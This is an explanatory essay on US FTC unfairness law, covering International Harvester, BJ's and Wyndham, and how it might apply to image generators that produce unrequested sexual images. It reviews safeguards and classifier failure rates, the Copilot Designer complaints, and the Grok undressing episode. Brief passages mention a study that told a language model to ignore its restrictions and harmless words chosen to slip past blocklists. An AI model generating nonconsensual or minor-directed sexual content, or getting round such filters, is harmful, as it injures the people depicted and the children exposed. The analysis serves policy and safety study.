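# Consumer protection unfairness law and unsafe outputs of generative AI models

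## What makes a practice unfair under US law

US consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive consumers and separately forbids them to treat consumers unfairly. The ban on unfairness is broader and harder to define. For example, an image generator might return a sexual image when a user asks for a picture of a woman reading on a beach. Nobody at the company chose to send that image, and the company may never have promised that its product would not produce one. A regulator could still act against the company for an unfair practice if its conduct meets a three-part test that Congress wrote into law in 1994.

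The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices both competition between firms and the treatment of consumers. Its authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, § 45 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2022), which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Section 5 covers most businesses, except banks, airlines and some others that have their own regulators.

Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. The FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. It need not prove that anyone was harmed, as Leslie Fair (2019) notes in an outline of FTC law, or weigh harm against benefits. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described deception in a 2003 paper as a kind of unfairness that the FTC can prove without this weighing,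 because a material falsehood almost never benefits consumers. If the maker of the image generator had advertised it as safe for children, the unrequested sexual image would make a fairly ordinary deception case. If the company had made no such claim, the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness, which requires it to address injury, avoidability and benefits separately.

### How the test took shape

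When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it banned only "unfair methods of competition" and declined to list them. The Supreme Court later quoted a Senate committee's explanation that there were too many unfair practices to define, and that after Congress had written twenty of them into the law "it would be quite possible to invent others." In 1931 the Court held that the FTC could act only where a practice hurt competitors. Congress responded in 1938 by adding the words "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," which let the FTC protect consumers directly. According to Beales, for the next 25 years the agency largely ignored the word "or" and called the practices it objected to "unfair and deceptive."

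That changed in 1964, when the FTC issued a rule on cigarette advertising and labelling and explained how it judged unfairness. It considered three factors:

- whether the practice offends public policy, as found in statutes, court decisions or other established sources;
- whether the practice is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous";
- whether the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

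The factors gained authority through a case that the FTC lost, *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). Sperry & Hutchinson was the largest issuer of trading stamps, which supermarkets and gas stations gave out with purchases and shoppers exchanged for goods. The company used lawsuits and threats of lawsuits to shut down independent exchanges where shoppers could swap or sell their stamps. The FTC ordered it to stop, but an appeals court threw the order out, holding that a practice could be unfair only if it violated the letter or the spirit of the antitrust laws. The Supreme Court rejected that view and held that the FTC, "like a court of equity," could consider public values beyond antitrust. The Court still refused to uphold the order, because the FTC's opinion had defended it on antitrust grounds alone and the justices would not accept reasons that the agency's lawyers supplied afterwards.

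The Court quoted the cigarette factors in a footnote, with apparent approval. Luke Herrine points out in a law review article, *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), that everything the Court wrote there about the scope of unfairness was dictum, a remark that is not necessary to the decision and is weaker as precedent. Many states nevertheless adopted the factors as their own test, and some still use them. By Beales's account, the FTC took the footnote as encouragement. It could now claim the power to ban a practice that offended public policy or seemed unethical, without considering what consumers would lose by the ban.

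By 1978 the FTC had seventeen rulemakings under way, and it nearly lost its unfairness power over one of them. The proposed rule would have banned all television advertising aimed at children under eight. For older children, up to about eleven, it would have banned advertisements for sugary foods shown to cause tooth decay and required advertisers of other sugary foods to add disclosures or pay for counter-advertising. Business groups were furious. *The Washington Post* called the FTC the "National Nanny," and Congress refused to fund the agency, which closed for several days.

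Beales and Herrine draw opposite lessons from this. Beales sees the proposal as the predictable result of a doctrine that let commissioners enforce their personal values. He also describes it as a ban on all advertising directed to children, which is an overstatement because the complete ban stopped at age eight. Herrine replies that Congress had itself pressed the FTC to look at children's advertising, that the agency's work was generally popular, and that a newly united business lobby changed Congress's position. Neither disputes that pressure from Congress produced what came next.

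On December 17, 1980, all five FTC commissioners signed a letter to two senators that lawyers now call the Unfairness Statement. It made consumer injury central to unfairness and set three conditions. The injury must be substantial, the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The commissioners dropped the "immoral, unethical" factor as redundant because they reasoned that truly unscrupulous conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy. They kept public policy mainly as evidence of injury, but reserved the right to rely on it alone where a legislature or court had already settled that a practice was harmful. They also wrote that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, which matters for claims about unwanted images.

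In the letter, the commissioners also explained when the government should step in. Normally, they wrote, shoppers compare products and avoid bad ones, and the market corrects itself. The FTC acts when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Their examples were sellers who withhold price or performance data, a furnace company whose workmen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owner bought something, and promoters of fake cures who preyed on cancer patients. An image generator that occasionally produces something sexual is not much like any of these, though the closest example is the seller who withholds information buyers need.

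### What the statute requires

In 1982 the FTC wrote to two other senators, recommended that Congress define unfairness by statute, and gave up the idea that public policy could support a case by itself. Congress took until 1994 to act. It then added subsection (n) to § 45, which denies the FTC any authority to call a practice unfair unless all of the following hold:

- The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers."
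- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury themselves.
- The injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition."

The words "likely to cause" mean that the FTC can act before people get hurt. The U.S. Code also allows the agency to consider established public policies along with all other evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for a finding of unfairness, which is a narrower rule than the one in the 1980 letter. For example, the FTC could cite laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person, genuine or generated, made or shared without that person's consent) as evidence that such images cause harm. But it would still have to prove the injury, and could not rest its case mainly on the argument that an image offends those laws or common decency.

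How much else the statute rules out depends on how one reads it. Beales thinks its purpose is to protect informed choice and to keep the FTC from second-guessing people who have made one. He gives fast food and fast cars as examples of things the agency should not ban. Herrine argues that officials who took over the FTC under President Reagan added this reading to a test whose words do not require it. He would let the agency deal more broadly with imbalances of power between sellers and consumers. The dispute matters less than usual, at least at the outset, for an image that nobody requested, because the FTC would not be overriding a user's choice to receive it.

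### International Harvester and the hot fuel

The FTC's opinion in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) best shows the whole test at work. From 1939 onward, the company made about 1.3 million gasoline-powered tractors (1.6 million according to the complaint) with the fuel tank above and behind the engine. Gasoline begins to boil at around 95 degrees Fahrenheit, a temperature the tank easily reached in ordinary work, and pressure could build up inside. If the driver then removed the fuel cap, hot gasoline could shoot out. In one of the company's tests, the jet rose twenty feet and emptied seven gallons from the tank. Engineers called this "fuel geysering," and a spark or a hot manifold could ignite the fuel. The record contained more than 90 incidents, including twelve in which people suffered significant burns, one of whom died.

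Harvester began to receive reports in 1955 and learned of the first injury in 1957. In 1958 it sent a bulletin to its dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on. In 1963 it added a line to the manuals for new tractors telling drivers not to remove the cap from a hot or running machine, but it did not explain the danger or warn owners of older tractors. In August 1980 the company finally wrote to some 630,000 customers, described the danger plainly and offered each of them a free new cap.

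The administrative law judge who tried the case found this long silence both deceptive and unfair. The commissioners agreed only that it was unfair. They reasoned that silence can deceive when a seller tells half the truth, or when the circumstances imply something false, as when a dealer sells a used product that looks new. Offering a tractor for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for use. That implied claim was true, because there were twelve injuries among 1.3 million tractors over more than forty years, or fewer than one per 100,000 tractors, and a risk that small did not make the tractors unfit.

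The commissioners called the remaining category a "pure omission," in which the seller says nothing about a subject, in circumstances that give its silence no particular meaning. They refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive. Consumers hold all kinds of mistaken beliefs, and a duty to correct every one would fill every advertisement with disclaimers. Pure omissions are also not usually deliberate, so nobody can presume that requiring a disclosure will do more good than harm. Only unfairness analysis includes the necessary weighing of benefits and harms.

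Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that Harvester had acted unfairly but called the rest of the majority's reasoning an "entirely novel and nearly incomprehensible theory of the law of deception." Precedent supported her, since the FTC had earlier found deception where sellers failed to disclose that a toy could break and injure a child's eyes, or that a fabric was highly flammable. The majority answered that those cases came from a time when unfairness law barely existed and lawyers had to argue everything as deception.

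The commissioners applied the three conditions for unfairness. They found the injury substantial, even though few people were hurt, because the burns were severe and one person had died. The benefit of not warning anyone was the money saved. Harvester's eventual warning campaign cost about $2.8 million, which the commissioners considered small compared with the injuries it could have prevented. They added that a clearly worded warning in the manual might have been enough.

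Whether drivers could reasonably have avoided the harm was a harder question. A driver who left the gas cap on while the tractor was hot was safe, and both the manuals and common sense advised doing so. The FTC held that this did not settle the question, because whether people can reasonably avoid a harm depends on whether they understand why a precaution matters as well as what it is. One farmer testified that he had taken off gas caps "many, many" times without trouble. Another said, "Not in my wildest imagination had I thought that could happen." Harvester's own engineers commonly removed the caps during tests.

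*International Harvester* is the natural place for an FTC lawyer to start, because the image generator, like the tractor, has a rare but serious malfunction that the maker knows about and users do not. But the FTC faulted the company for failing to warn users, and stressed in its opinion that nobody had charged it with designing the tractor badly. A company could answer a similar complaint by clearly warning users that its generator sometimes produces sexual images, without preventing the images. To require a company to change the model itself, the FTC would need authority beyond this case.

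### From investigation to settlement

Most of what might supply that authority is settlements, because of how FTC cases run. The FTC (2025) explains that an investigation usually begins in private. In consumer protection matters, the staff can issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to hand over documents, give testimony or answer written questions. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, they may issue a complaint, which is an accusation rather than a finding.

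A company that contests an FTC complaint goes to trial before an administrative law judge, who writes an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, the same body that issued the complaint. If the Commission orders the company to stop, the company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction.

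A company that prefers to settle signs a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order and waives court review without admitting liability. The FTC puts the proposed order out for public comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final. If the FTC has already sued in federal court, the settlement may also need a judge's approval, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, noted in comments to the agency. The consent order binds the company for years, and each violation exposes it to a civil penalty.

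Fighting an unfairness case instead of settling can take years, as *International Harvester* shows. The company refused a consent order, and the trial took 34 days, with 50 witnesses, roughly 500 exhibits and 5,662 pages of transcript. Commissioner Paul Rand Dixon had voted against bringing the case because Harvester had already mailed its warnings and was about to distribute the new caps. Four years after the complaint, when Dixon had left the agency, the commissioners found a violation but issued no order, partly because the mailing had done everything an order could do and partly because the company no longer made gasoline tractors. Few companies would want to go through that to clear their name, especially when a first breach of Section 5 generally carries no civil penalty and they can settle without admitting a violation.

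The typical FTC case ends with a consent order whose legal theory no judge has examined. The complaint states what the commissioners believed, and the order states what one company agreed to, perhaps only because agreeing was cheaper than a trial. Congress also gives consent orders less force than litigated ones. When the FTC has decided in a contested case that a practice is unfair, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the same practice knowing it to be unlawful, typically after sending them a copy of the decision. Congress excluded consent orders from that provision in 1994 by adding the words "other than a consent order", in the same act that defined unfairness. A developer can therefore learn how the FTC is thinking from a rival's consent order, but the order does not expose the developer to penalties.

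The FTC relies on its settlements when it explains the law. In 1980 the commissioners wrote that health and safety risks could make a practice unfair, citing a 1973 consent agreement with Philip Morris over free sample razor blades that small children might have got hold of. The FTC cited that agreement again in *International Harvester*, along with a settlement over a television advertisement that showed a child cooking without an adult. Both conclusions seem sensible, but neither had been tested in a contested hearing.

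Courts have occasionally reviewed the FTC's use of its unfairness power. Herrine finds that, after some early hostility, they have mostly deferred to the agency, checking whether its reasoning was consistent and its evidence sufficient. He warns that the Supreme Court's growing skepticism toward federal agencies may end this deference. No court reviewed the FTC's decision in *International Harvester*, because the statute gives a right of review only to a company under an order, and the FTC left Harvester without one.

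## How models come to produce explicit images nobody asked for

An unrequested sexual image can result from the model's training images, software that rewrites the user's request, a setting in the app, or a filter that failed to stop the image. The company may be able to prevent the image at any of these points, though by different means. International Harvester's engineers, by contrast, could trace the hot fuel to a tank that sat too near the engine.

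Sexual output can also hurt different people, depending on the situation:

- A user receives sexual content that the request did not ask for. The person harmed is the user.
- A user asks for a sexual image of a real person and gets it. The harm falls on the depicted person, who may never have used the product.
- A minor receives sexual content, whether or not the minor asked for it.

These categories can overlap, as when a user asks for an ordinary picture of a celebrity and gets a nude one. An adult's request for a sexual image of a real child belongs with other requests for images of real people, because the child is the person depicted.

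### From prompt to picture

Developers train an image model on a huge collection of captioned pictures. In the most common design, called a diffusion model, they add random noise to each picture and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, a numerical version of the user's prompt steers the result toward pictures whose captions resembled it. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) explains that Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, does this on a compressed version of the picture, which reduced the computing power needed for good image generation enough that many people could run it. Because the starting noise varies, the same prompt can produce a harmless picture on one try and a sexual one on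 the next.

A prompt specifies only a small part of an image. A user who asks for a woman reading on a beach has not specified her clothes, her pose or the camera angle, so the model fills these in based on training images with similar captions. Many of those images came from the open internet. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that researchers have found pornography in large training datasets, and misogynistic stereotypes and images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

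Researchers at Google gave the problem a name and a definition. In Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, "harm amplification" occurs when

H(i) > H(t) + τ

where t is the prompt, i is the image, H scores how harmful each is on its own, and τ is a margin that each company must choose for its own product. One of their examples is the prompt "black gay man," for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a sexualized image. The researchers then changed one term at a time and kept the same starting noise. Changing the man's race made little difference, but changing his sexual orientation made the image much less sexual. The model had apparently learned to connect the word "gay" with sexual pictures.

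An analysis of 1,125 prompts and images from a public contest to find failures in DALL·E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion found that the models oversexualized women significantly more often than men, but found no such difference for violence. These models are now old, and because the contestants were looking for failures, we can't use the results to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them.

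The bias toward sexualizing women has persisted across at least two generations of models. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium. Their prompts asked for a front photo of a man or woman of a given race, usually with one trait such as "intelligent" or "unhappy." The researchers inspected the images themselves and found that both models tended to show women with more bare skin around the neck, shoulders and chest. An automatic detector also flagged images of women as unsafe for work more often than images of men.

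Developers' choices about training data may add to the problem. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines a tool that developers use to select attractive training pictures. The tool favors pictures of women. The paper predicts that this will increase the risk of sexual images but does not measure the effect.

### Rewritten prompts and "spicy" settings

A product may rewrite a user's prompt before sending it to the image model. When OpenAI put its DALL·E 3 image model into ChatGPT in 2023, it used the language model GPT-4 to turn vague requests into detailed ones. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, this also let the company replace the names of public figures with generic descriptions. But the rewriting sometimes added people nobody had asked for. In one case, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and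 a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings. That result was only odd, but when the rewriting adds a young woman to a scene, the image model could also sexualize her.

A preset can change a request more directly. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge tested Grok Imagine, an image and video tool from Elon Musk's company xAI (*Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes*, 2025). She asked for "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and got more than 30 still images. To turn one of them, showing Swift in a skirt and halter top, into a video, she selected "spicy" from four presets. On this first attempt, the tool produced a video of Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong, although the reporter had never typed a request for nudity.

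Whether this counts as unrequested output is debatable. Someone who selects "spicy" presumably expects something suggestive, and some of the reporter's other videos showed only swaying or gestures. But a user wouldn't necessarily expect nudity from that word, and Swift had no say either way. The still-image generator returned blank squares when the reporter asked it for nudes, yet the video preset produced nudity from an innocent prompt. With pictures of children, the preset added only ordinary movement. xAI had therefore restricted the preset for some subjects, and its policy already banned pornographic likenesses of real people.

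### What each safeguard can catch

Companies place safeguards before, during and after image generation, and some of them are useless against an innocent prompt.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing explicit pictures before training | Some of the model's ability to draw sexual content at all | Explicit pictures the filter misses, and suggestive ones it leaves in |
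| Refusals by the chat model | Openly sexual requests | Innocent requests that lead to sexual images |
| Prompt classifiers and lists of blocked words | Requests that contain banned terms or look sexual | Innocent requests, and harmless words chosen to get a forbidden result |
| Prompt rewriting | Names of real people and some risky wording | Sexual details that the image model adds later |
| Output classifiers | Sexual images from any cause, before the user sees them | Images that the classifier misjudges |

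OpenAI's approach has changed little since DALL·E 3. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced a successor that could also transform pictures supplied by the user, and listed three safeguards: refusals by the chat model, blocks on prompts and blocks on finished images. A user who wants a nude of a classmate has to get past all three, but if a user asks for a picnic and the model produces a sexual image, only the block on finished images can stop it, because the request was harmless.

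Filtering the training data helps earlier in the process, but it is imprecise. OpenAI found that broad filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of images of women, which made the model less likely to generate women. For DALL·E 3, it replaced those filters with narrower ones aimed at graphic content. This left more suggestive images in the training data, so OpenAI had to rely more on the output classifier.

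OpenAI's first attempt at that classifier shows why checking prompts is not enough. The company labeled training images by whether the prompt was safe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images, so the classifier learned from wrong labels. OpenAI cleaned up the labels with a Microsoft image-checking service. It also pasted small sexual images into harmless ones to teach the classifier to notice small explicit areas, and ran the finished classifier on three overlapping sections of each picture.

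With these changes, the classifier caught 93.9% of the racy images in data from an early user trial, up from 73.5%. On 64 especially hard images, many of them with only a small offensive area, it caught 50, up from one. On a separate test set, false alarms fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. These figures are for a 2023 system, but they show how much a company can improve a filter by working on it. The improved classifier still missed about one in sixteen racy images from the trial.

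General-purpose moderation tools can do much worse. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested three tools on 1,500 AI-generated images that people had labeled. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 30.4% of the sexual images, though 98.2% of the images it flagged were sexual. Amazon's Rekognition caught 70.7%, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. Google's ShieldGemma did no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the tools were trained mainly on real photographs and do poorly on generated images. All three were tested at a fixed cutoff. A company could catch more sexual images by lowering the cutoff, but it would also block more harmless ones.

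A company could also compare the image with the request, which targets the kind of image that prompt filters cannot stop. Hao and colleagues tried a method that sorts the harm scores of the prompt and the image into five bands and flags any image in a higher band than its prompt. On the contest data, it found 95% of the cases of sexual amplification, and 91% of its flags were correct. The method needs reliable scores for both text and images, and it might do worse on ordinary traffic, where real cases are much rarer.

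### DALL·E 3 and Copilot Designer

OpenAI knew about unrequested sexual images before it released DALL·E 3. Early versions occasionally produced suggestive pictures from prompts about a person enjoying a picnic, a shocked woman named Sarah with her mouth open, or "two men chasing a woman as she runs away." The company saw this with people of all genders, but especially women.

To prevent unrequested racy images, OpenAI had its system send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a special flag whenever the output classifier detected a racy image. The classifier then steered the denoising process away from sexual content. OpenAI reported that the rate of unrequested racy or borderline images "dropped to 0.7%" at launch, but it gave no starting rate, so readers can't calculate the improvement. OpenAI had also chosen test prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so the rate for everyday requests was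 probably lower.

Five months later, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, told the FTC that the problem persisted in Copilot Designer, the company's image generator built on DALL·E 3. Jones had spent months testing the product. In a letter to FTC Chair Lina Khan, quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that the prompt "car accident" sometimes returned "an inappropriate, sexually objectified image of a woman." Windows Central described pictures of women kneeling in their underwear beside a wrecked car and reported that CNBC had generated similar images.

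Jones's letter described a tendency rather than a rate, so it does not contradict OpenAI's 0.7% figure. Even a very low rate would produce many such images in a popular product. OpenAI had also warned that safeguards differed between ChatGPT and its interface for other software, so a rate measured in one product may not apply to another. This matters when one company (the developer) trains the model and another (the deployer) offers it to the public. Microsoft could add its own filters to Copilot Designer, but it depended on OpenAI's training of the model.

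The letter is most useful as evidence of what Microsoft knew. Jones had reported the images internally in December 2023. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and the company refused. He then asked for disclosures in the product. Under *International Harvester*, the FTC can more easily support this request than the first, since the tractor company's fault was its failure to warn.

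### How often harmless prompts go wrong

More recent studies report very different rates. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, found explicit content in 22% of images. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers trained on safe-for-work images. The starting prompts were plain descriptions, such as "a man with grey hair," with a request for a realistic full-length photo. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 of the results, with three raters per image, on a six-point scale covering nudity and sexualization. Prompts with supposedly unattractive features, such as a wide nose, produced more sexual images than other prompts.

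The 22% figure is probably higher than what a user would see after typing a simple request. For half the images, the researchers had a language model expand the prompt into a longer description and told it to ignore its usual restrictions. This step may have introduced some of the sexual content. The raters also agreed only moderately on what counted as sexualized.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues found a far lower rate with ordinary news captions, which they used as a harmless comparison for the deliberately offensive prompts in their main experiments. They gave the captions to five open models with the external filters turned off and had people rate 250 of the images. Two or three were sexual, or about 1% (the paper's tables differ by one image). Prompts that asked for gore but not sex produced sexual content about 8% of the time.

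News captions often describe politicians, meetings and events, whereas Dinkar and colleagues asked for full-length pictures of people's bodies. That difference alone could explain much of the gap. Two or three images are also too few to give a precise rate. Although the study appeared in October 2026, all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither study tested a current commercial product with its filters on. If the true rate in some product were 1%, a million harmless requests would still produce about 10,000 sexual images.

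### When users ask for images of real people

In the largest documented episode, users requested the images. On December 29, 2025, X, Musk's social network, gave users a feature for altering photos with Grok, xAI's chatbot. They could reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes," as AFP reported in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok posted the results publicly on X. Several countries banned the chatbot, and lawsuits followed.

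The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated how many sexualized images Grok made between December 29 and January 8. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the total of about 4.6 million and, with the help of AI analysis, classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualized. Applying that share to the total gave 3,002,712 sexualized images, the figure reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall.

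With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, so chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could matter more than chance for both figures.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gave a separate, lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, or 41% of the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. The newspaper used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The Center also counted men and children. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to a report carried by the news aggregator Newswav, so the two counts of women are closer than the overall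 totals.

Neither total measures nonconsensual intimate imagery, because "sexualized" covers more than nudity and the Center did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news noted in *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, but a smaller study of the requests suggests that most did not. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. It is unclear from the article how well those posts represent Grok's users.

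In these cases, the prompts made clear what users wanted, so chat refusals and prompt filters could have stopped many of these requests. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14. It made these changes within about two weeks, which suggests that it could have launched the feature with similar limits. The restrictions were incomplete, though. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos.

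### When the user is a minor

A model can work as its developer intended and still send sexual content to a child. Grok Imagine's "spicy" setting was meant for adults, but The Verge's reporter found that she had to enter her year of birth only once and didn't have to prove it, so a thirteen-year-old could have entered a false year. Better image filters would not fix this unless the company also knew which users were children or applied the same limits to everyone.

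Marketing can make the problem worse. According to WHDH, a Boston television station, Jones criticized Microsoft for promoting Copilot Designer as safe, including for children, despite the risks he had reported. A child who typed "car accident" could then receive a sexual image without asking for one or lying about their age.

Text models can also produce sexual content that nobody asked for. Companion chatbots play a friend or romantic partner and write each reply by predicting what might plausibly come next in the conversation, so a flirtatious character or an ambiguous remark can lead to a sexual advance. These messages are harder to filter than a single picture because a message may seem harmless without the rest of the conversation.

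In *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson* (2025), the two senators asked the FTC to assess whether AI systems expose minors to grooming, sexual exploitation or sexually explicit content. They also asked it to investigate whether companies promote chatbots to young people as companions and design them to prolong harmful conversations. They called for companies to disclose the limits of their safeguards and report failures to outside bodies, including the FTC. Such reports would give the agency a count of how often the safeguards fail, which Jones's letter could not provide.

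## How data security cases turned the test into a duty of care

*International Harvester* supports an order to warn users. To make a company repair its image generator as well, the FTC would probably rely on its data security cases. Since 2005 the FTC has used unfairness law to make businesses take reasonable care of personal information, although Congress has passed security laws only for particular fields, such as financial institutions and websites for children.

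The FTC's earlier security cases relied on deception. A company had promised in its privacy policy to protect customers' data and then failed to do so. The FTC could not use this theory against a company that had made no such promise.

### A retailer that had promised nothing

The FTC dropped the need for a promise in the FTC's *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005). BJ's ran about 150 warehouse stores in the eastern United States. When a member paid by card, the store's computers read the magnetic stripe and sent the details to the bank for approval. The same store networks had wireless access points for inventory scanners, which gave outsiders a possible way in. According to the FTC, from November 2003 to February 2004 BJ's:

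- did not encrypt card details on its store networks;
- kept them in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default user name and password;
- did not use readily available measures to limit wireless access;
- did too little to detect intruders or investigate security problems;
- kept the details for up to 30 days, when it no longer needed them and bank rules forbade it.

Around the same time, thieves made several million dollars of purchases with counterfeit copies of cards that customers had used at BJ's. Banks cancelled and reissued thousands of cards, which left customers unable to use their credit or bank accounts. By May 2005, outstanding claims came to about $13 million, according to an FTC press release. The FTC alleged that a hacker "could have used" the wireless access points, but it did not identify one. It also pointed out that the counterfeit cards carried the same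 information that BJ's had stored.

The law firm Kelley Drye told clients in *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* that the FTC had never before brought a case solely over poor safeguards. The agency meant the case to have wide effect. On June 16, 2005, the day it announced the settlement, its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, testified before a Senate committee. According to Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005), she said that Section 5 required all companies with sensitive data to have procedures for securing it if failing to do so was likely to cause substantial injury.

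The legal step itself took one paragraph of the complaint. The FTC named the unfair practice as the "failure to employ reasonable and appropriate security measures" and then recited the three statutory conditions. By treating an omission as the practice, it turned a ban on harmful conduct into a duty to prevent harm. What a company gains from such an omission is mostly the money it saves, as in *International Harvester*, so the third condition becomes a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent. In simplified form, leaving out a precaution is unfair when

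(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of injury without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the size of the injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and C is the cost of the precaution. Judges make much the same comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent. The FTC put no numbers on the precautions that BJ's had left out, and it hardly needed to, because changing a default password costs almost nothing.

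### Wyndham and fair notice

Most of the companies the FTC pursued after BJ's also settled. By August 2015 the agency had brought more than fifty cases over poor security, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Wyndham, a hotel group, was one company that fought. It licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and managed the computer systems where they kept guests' card details.

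Hackers got into those systems three times. In April 2008 they entered through a hotel in Phoenix, guessed passwords until they reached an administrator account, and took the details of more than 500,000 accounts. In March 2009 they took card details for about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham did not notice for two months, and then found malware from the first attack on more than thirty hotels' systems. In late 2009 hackers took the details of about 69,000 more customers, and Wyndham learned of it only when a credit card company passed on complaints. The FTC put the fraud at $10.6 million or more. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros," the name of the company that made the software.

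The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, and Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took the FTC's allegations as true and considered whether unfairness could cover data security at all.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. The judges answered that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm that someone else causes, and that Wyndham could hardly call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. The company also argued that Congress would not have passed security laws for particular industries if the FTC already had a general power. The judges replied that those laws did something new by requiring the FTC to write rules and, in some cases, making its job easier. Wyndham also warned that the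 FTC would soon be suing supermarkets that were "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels." The judges called this alarmist and said that a supermarket should hardly be immune if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

The decision offers less guidance for a case over images on whether the harm was avoidable. The FTC had argued that guests could not avoid the harm, partly because Wyndham's privacy policy overstated its security. Wyndham did not dispute this, so the judges never decided whether guests could have protected themselves if the company had made no claims about its security.

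Wyndham's other main argument was that it lacked fair notice. Due process forbids the government to punish people under a law too vague to warn them, and Wyndham said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC required. Courts apply that demanding standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, because the agency can choose any reasonable interpretation and businesses may struggle to predict which one. But Wyndham had also insisted, seven times by the judges' count, that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The judges accepted this and reasoned that if a court was going to interpret the statute for itself, Wyndham needed notice only of the statute. It had that notice as long as it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. The Supreme Court abandoned the main form of deference to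 agencies in 2024, so this lower standard may now apply more widely.

Wyndham did not argue that its practices passed the statute's cost-benefit test. The FTC had accused it of using no firewall at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, rather than weak versions of either. A 2007 FTC guide for businesses had warned against many of these practices, and in 2006 the agency had made five closely similar allegations against a payment processor, CardSystems Solutions. The judges wrote that after the second attack it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could find Wyndham's security inadequate. They did not decide whether it was, and Wyndham settled a few months later.

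### The leaked patient file

LabMD, a laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer, fought the FTC for longer and won. Tjoflat (2018) recounts in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that somebody broke company policy in about 2005 by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager set the program to share her "My Documents" folder, which from July 2007 to May 2008 contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 patients. Between two and five million people were on the file-sharing network at any given time.

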